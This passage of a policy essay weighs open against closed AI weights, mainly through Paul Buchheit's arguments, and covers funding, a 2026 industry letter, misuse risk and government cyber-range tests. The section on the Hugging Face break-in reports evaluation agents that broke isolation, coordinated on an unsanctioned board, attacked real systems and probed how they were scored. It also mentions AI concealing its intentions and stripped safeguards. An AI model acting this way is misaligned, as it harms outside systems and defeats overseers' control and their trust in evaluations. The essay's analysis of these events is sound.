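Their claim that only a few giants can build large models has held up less well. Moonshot, a start-up, has built them, although Alibaba is among its investors. The benefit from free labour has probably also shrunk. *Open Weight Durability*, an essay of September 2026, argues that most models are now so similar that developers can swap one for another in the same software. A company gains little by attracting developers who can leave so easily.

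Krikorian (2026), though, in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, expects that if models are interchangeable, control will move to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what the model can remember and which accounts and files it can use. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open software. He compares users of closed harnesses to farmers who bought their tractors but could not access the software that ran them. He advises developers to keep an assistant's memory in a format they can take elsewhere and to have a second model ready.

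Buchheit's argument is almost entirely about models, and it doesn't address how stored data can make it hard to switch providers. Gmail, which he created, has this problem. He hid the delete button in a menu because he wanted people to keep every message, and a searchable record of someone's whole correspondence is a strong reason not to change email providers. An AI assistant that has read all those messages would be harder still to leave, even if its model were open.

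### Who will keep paying

Krikorian reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only about 4 per cent of the revenue. This saves users money but makes it harder to fund new open models from the earnings of earlier ones.

*Open Weight Durability* argues that companies have kept releasing open weights because of temporary conditions, including excessive investment in AI and the lead OpenAI and Anthropic have over everyone else. Its author expects that a Chinese company would stop publishing weights if its models overtook Claude and GPT, and thinks Meta favoured open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead.

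The prediction about China is plausible, but companies that are behind don't always publish their weights, though they have a reason to. Meta turned away from open models after Llama 4 disappointed people. When Lambert ranked the developers in July 2026, Meta was sixth and its best model was still closed.

Buchheit would prefer open models to be funded by a sponsor that profits from them indirectly. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when people have more models to run on them. By Buchheit's reasoning about incentives, such a sponsor should be more reliable than one acting on good intentions. But Nvidia already dominates the market for AI chips, and sponsoring open models would also give it a large role in deciding which ones exist.

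Governments could pay instead, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently joined OpenAI, thinks they probably will if open models come to dominate. In a post on 17 July 2026, the day after K3's announcement, he praised the model but called open weights "inherently decelerationist". He meant that they discourage spending on the most advanced AI, because companies cannot earn back the cost of a model if something nearly as good is free. He called the likely result, AI provided by the state as a public service, "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape". He said that so-called accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had lobbied him when he was in government for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models there and give them away.

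Ball's new job made many readers suspicious. In *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, Dellinger (2026) suggested that Ball's real concern was OpenAI's profits. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Mowshowitz replied that Ball had made this kind of argument long before OpenAI hired him. Ball had also said that he might be fine with models like K3 being open, and he had predicted that the administration would discourage the use of Chinese models, rather than asking it to do so.

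The first half of Ball's argument supports Buchheit. If free models cut the profits of the leading companies, they also limit the power those companies can build up. Tan had described the same effect on Lightcone two years earlier and thought it a clever move by Meta. Lambert agrees with Ball that open models will slow investment in the frontier, but thinks this is good for society because it leaves more time to solve hard problems and spreads influence more widely.

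The second half is more awkward for Buchheit, who distrusts governments at least as much as large companies. A government that paid for open models could not take back the ones it had published, but it would choose what to train next and what to leave out. Ball overstates how certain this outcome is. Moonshot and Meta released large open models in 2026 without turning AI into a public utility, and Mowshowitz mentions Android, which Google gives away because it makes money in other ways. But Buchheit has not said who should pay if companies lose interest, and public money is the most obvious alternative.

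### The letter of July 2026

The coalition that Buchheit called for in 2024 now exists in some form. On 24 July 2026, while the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, a group of companies published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Willison reports in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies and organisations had signed it by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI joined later, and Anthropic published its own response instead of signing.

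The signatories made an argument much like Buchheit's. They warned that relying on a small number of closed models weakens competition and "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". They also defended distillation as a normal way to improve models, which matters to smaller developers that cannot afford to start from scratch.

Y Combinator signed the letter as a company, which is consistent with its earlier opposition to SB 1047. The company's signature does not show what Buchheit himself thinks of the letter.

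The list of signatories would probably not surprise Widder and colleagues, who began their research after noticing that large technology companies were among the loudest supporters of exemptions for open AI. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers and Nvidia sells the chips inside them, so all three can make money from a model that its developer gives away. Buchheit would not hold that against them, since he said the same of Meta. But they are also among the large companies he worried about when he warned of concentrated power.

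## The objection from misuse and loss of control

Buchheit told Solana that "AI is truly dangerous", and he didn't say that the people asking for regulation had bad intentions. He thinks they have chosen the wrong remedy, because "centralizing the power only increases the risk of harm".

Buchheit gave most of his reasons on Lightcone. He said that people who fear AI want a secret government laboratory to develop it, and "that's how you get Skynet", the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He thinks the best chance of a good outcome is to develop AI in the open, with people of many different views working on it. He doesn't explain why this would be safer. Presumably he has Linux in mind, where thousands of programmers can read the code and catch one another's mistakes. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter companies signed that July, argues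 explicitly that open models let a broad community of researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

Buchheit also thinks cautious people ignore the downsides of caution. He told Solana that anyone who stops bad things from happening also stops good ones, and that people who insist on perfection get nothing. He would accept a result that is 80 per cent good. That is a sensible standard for email, but applying it to AI assumes that everyone can live with the other 20 per cent.

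Buchheit also fears a catastrophe. He told Lightcone that AI could create "a totalitarian system from which escape is impossible", in which humans end up as something like zoo animals. Both sides therefore fear a mistake that nobody can undo, which for Buchheit is handing over control and for his critics is publishing a dangerous model.

### "Doomers"

Buchheit calls people who expect disaster "doomers", and says they always push for central control. His main example is *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 book in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Buchheit was the fourth of five children, and strangers in shops gave his mother nasty looks for having so many. He recalls that the book advocated mandatory sterilisation, and Ehrlich did defend compulsion if persuasion failed.

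The famines Ehrlich predicted did not come, and the fear of them did harm. India sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under heavy pressure. That is a good reason to distrust drastic remedies, but Ehrlich's mistake about harvests has no bearing on whether the present warning is true, or on what an AI model could do to a hospital's network.

Buchheit also cites only false alarms. But in 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. They wanted governments to restrict the gases, and they were right.

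### What a developer gives up

Zvi Mowshowitz set out the opposing case when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He expected that model to do more good than harm, but he was dismayed that Zuckerberg seemed ready to publish whatever Meta built next, however capable it was.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains how releasing a model's weights limits its developer's control. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses all these options. Others can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. A single malicious user is enough to cause some kinds of harm, even if millions of other people use the model well.

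Mowshowitz also explained why the comparison with Linux fails. A security hole in Linux usually harms the person running it, so he wants it fixed. Someone who uses an AI model to attack others has no wish to repair its safeguards, and may have removed them himself. Researchers can find a flaw in an open model and publish a better version, but they can't make the attacker install it.

Anthropic published its position three days after the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. He thought it would be useless to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, open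 or closed.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from rules that open developers find hard to meet. Applying the same test to everyone would not remove this advantage. If a closed model turns out to be good at hacking, its developer can still sell it and monitor the customers, but an open developer might have to keep the weights private, as under SB 1047. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic leaves readers to draw the obvious conclusion.

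Alexander, a blogger who has long worried about AI, is neutral on open models. He expects criminals to use them to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments to then panic and ban them. He thinks campaigning for a ban before then would fail and use up all the goodwill that people like him have. He would not wait for damage from an AI that might turn against humans, because a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it was ready. But he thinks open models add only a limited amount to that danger. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, or make it reliably do what people intend, so the companies that keep their models closed don't have it under control either. If they learn how, their lead of about six months over open models would give them time to prepare.

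If a government waited to ban open models until one had caused damage, it could stop the next release, but the attackers' model would still be on thousands of hard drives. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the first open model that can cause a disaster causes a fairly small one.

None of these critics was replying to Buchheit. Mowshowitz was answering Zuckerberg, and Alexander and Amodei were responding to the July letter and the debate around it.

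### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models often reply that critics should count only the marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and concluded that there was too little research to measure marginal risk properly.

OpenAI tried to measure the risk of misuse before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might get out of it. This was the right version to test, because an attacker would not leave the safeguards in place. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had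 rated below its "High" level of danger. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could do in biology. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result is weak evidence about the much stronger open models of 2026.

A series of releases also creates a problem for the marginal-risk test. If regulators compare each open model with the one before it, each release may look harmless even when the total increase in risk is large.

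Actual attacks give some support to both sides. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC says attackers' costs have fallen largely because they can combine free hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to other companies' models. But it also says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, and good security practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks. Open models have so far made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, which still matters to small companies that were previously not worth a human hacker's time.

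There are few biological attacks to study. Alexander is reassured that most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and thinks the first deaths would prompt governments to act. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no smaller attack before a far deadlier one.

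Amodei is less confident. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The past record does not settle the question, because it mostly involves agents such as anthrax and ricin, which do not spread from person to person.

### How soon open models could catch up

The UK's AISI tests models' hacking ability partly on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On average K3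 reached step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5.

The time it takes an open model to catch up depends on the test:

| Test | Closed model | Comparable open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 months |
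| At least one complete run of The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | about 3 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Open models can also be much cheaper to use. The institute estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

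Closed models have since moved well ahead again. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

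The simulated network had nobody defending it, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the result. But that matters less for an open model, because its users can remove the safeguards themselves.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, people could first download one with similar skill between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. This is an extrapolation from a few tests, and AISI has not predicted it. AISI warned in July that it could not tell from its figures whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models had made since April.

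There are reasons to expect a longer wait. Kimi K3 was still weak at exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a usable attack. Tested on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it never got Chrome to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. Chinese developers are also short of chips, and a company that builds a more capable model may decide, or be told, not to publish it. But a criminal may need to succeed only once, and K3 needed only about three months to complete The Last Ones once.

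### Whether defenders need open models

The signatories of the July letter accept that nobody can control the weights after release, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The security researcher Joshua Saxe develops this argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He writes that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so he thinks defenders have more to gain.

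Much of this is an argument for giving defenders access to good models, whether open or closed. Saxe himself says attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams would spot and block them, and that attackers can make open models more useful by removing the safety training. He wants companies to offer their best cyber models widely but monitor the users. He also wants more American open releases, partly because he thinks abandoning that market would be risky.

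A case involving PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fits this part of his argument. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026) that security researchers had used models from OpenAI and Google to find two critical flaws in PHP. The flaws were among a series of disclosures called "Black October". They led Nathan Lambert, who generally supports open models, to ask in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether he had underestimated the danger. He thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like the system working, as more people joined the effort to patch the internet.

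Defenders have a better reason to want open weights. Bianco (2026) complains in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security group Talos, that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to an attack. A hospital under attack can't wait for a vendor to decide whether its questions sound suspicious. This is Buchheit's gatekeeper problem in a setting where the delay could hurt people, and running an open model on the hospital's own computers would solve it.

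But attackers and defenders with equal access to AI may not benefit equally. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more at first, because organisations cannot yet rely on automated defences. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a hundred mistakes, but a defender who runs an agent on a working hospital network could shut down the hospital. Access to a model helps even less against a new biological virus, since people still have to make and distribute the vaccine.

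### The break-in at Hugging Face

Buchheit's warning about closed laboratories was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

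This does weaken the idea that AI is safe as long as a large company keeps it on its own servers. OpenAI wasn't unusually careless. Martin writes that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

It's harder to show that open weights would have prevented the break-in. Outsiders who could study the model might have noticed the agents' behaviour sooner, but they might also have set off the same behaviour on their own machines. OpenAI could at least stop its agents and let METR investigate. California could also sue the company, and it did, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If a thousand people had been running the agents privately, nobody could have stopped all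 the agents, and the state might not have known whom to sue.

The incident is a strong argument for letting outsiders inspect what closed companies do. Buchheit assumes that publishing the models is the way to get this, but METR investigated without OpenAI publishing any weights.

### Positions in between

Most proposals fall between publishing everything and banning open models. One is staged release, in which a developer holds back the full model while watching for problems. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. For a model that is good at hacking, the developer could let defenders use it first and publish the weights after they had fixed the flaws it found. The lag between closed and open models already gives defenders some time, but the lag has been shrinking, and many organisations take longer than four months to update old software.

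Buchheit's premises are compatible with a six-month delay. He fears permanent control, and everyone would still own the model once the delay ended. He would have more reason to object if a regulator could keep extending the delay.

Developers could also keep only the dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times better than earlier methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

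Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. A model without those skills would be a poor programmer.

Even in biology, Buchheit could fairly ask who chooses what to remove. He complains that platforms suppressed discussion of where COVID-19 came from, and a model trained without detailed virology might be bad at discussing that question. A narrow filter could remove laboratory methods and keep the history and public debate, but users would have to trust the developer to draw the line there, or be able to check the training data.

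Mandatory testing is the hardest of these proposals to reconcile with his views. He told Solana that control over AI "inevitably ends up captured", meaning that interest groups would take it over for their own purposes. If that is always true, he can't accept any official tester, no matter how dangerous the model is. But he also concedes that a large company needs some gatekeepers, so he doesn't object to every check. A tester that could block a release only for a short, published list of abilities, such as helping to make a pandemic virus, would have far less power over speech than one that could block it for misinformation.
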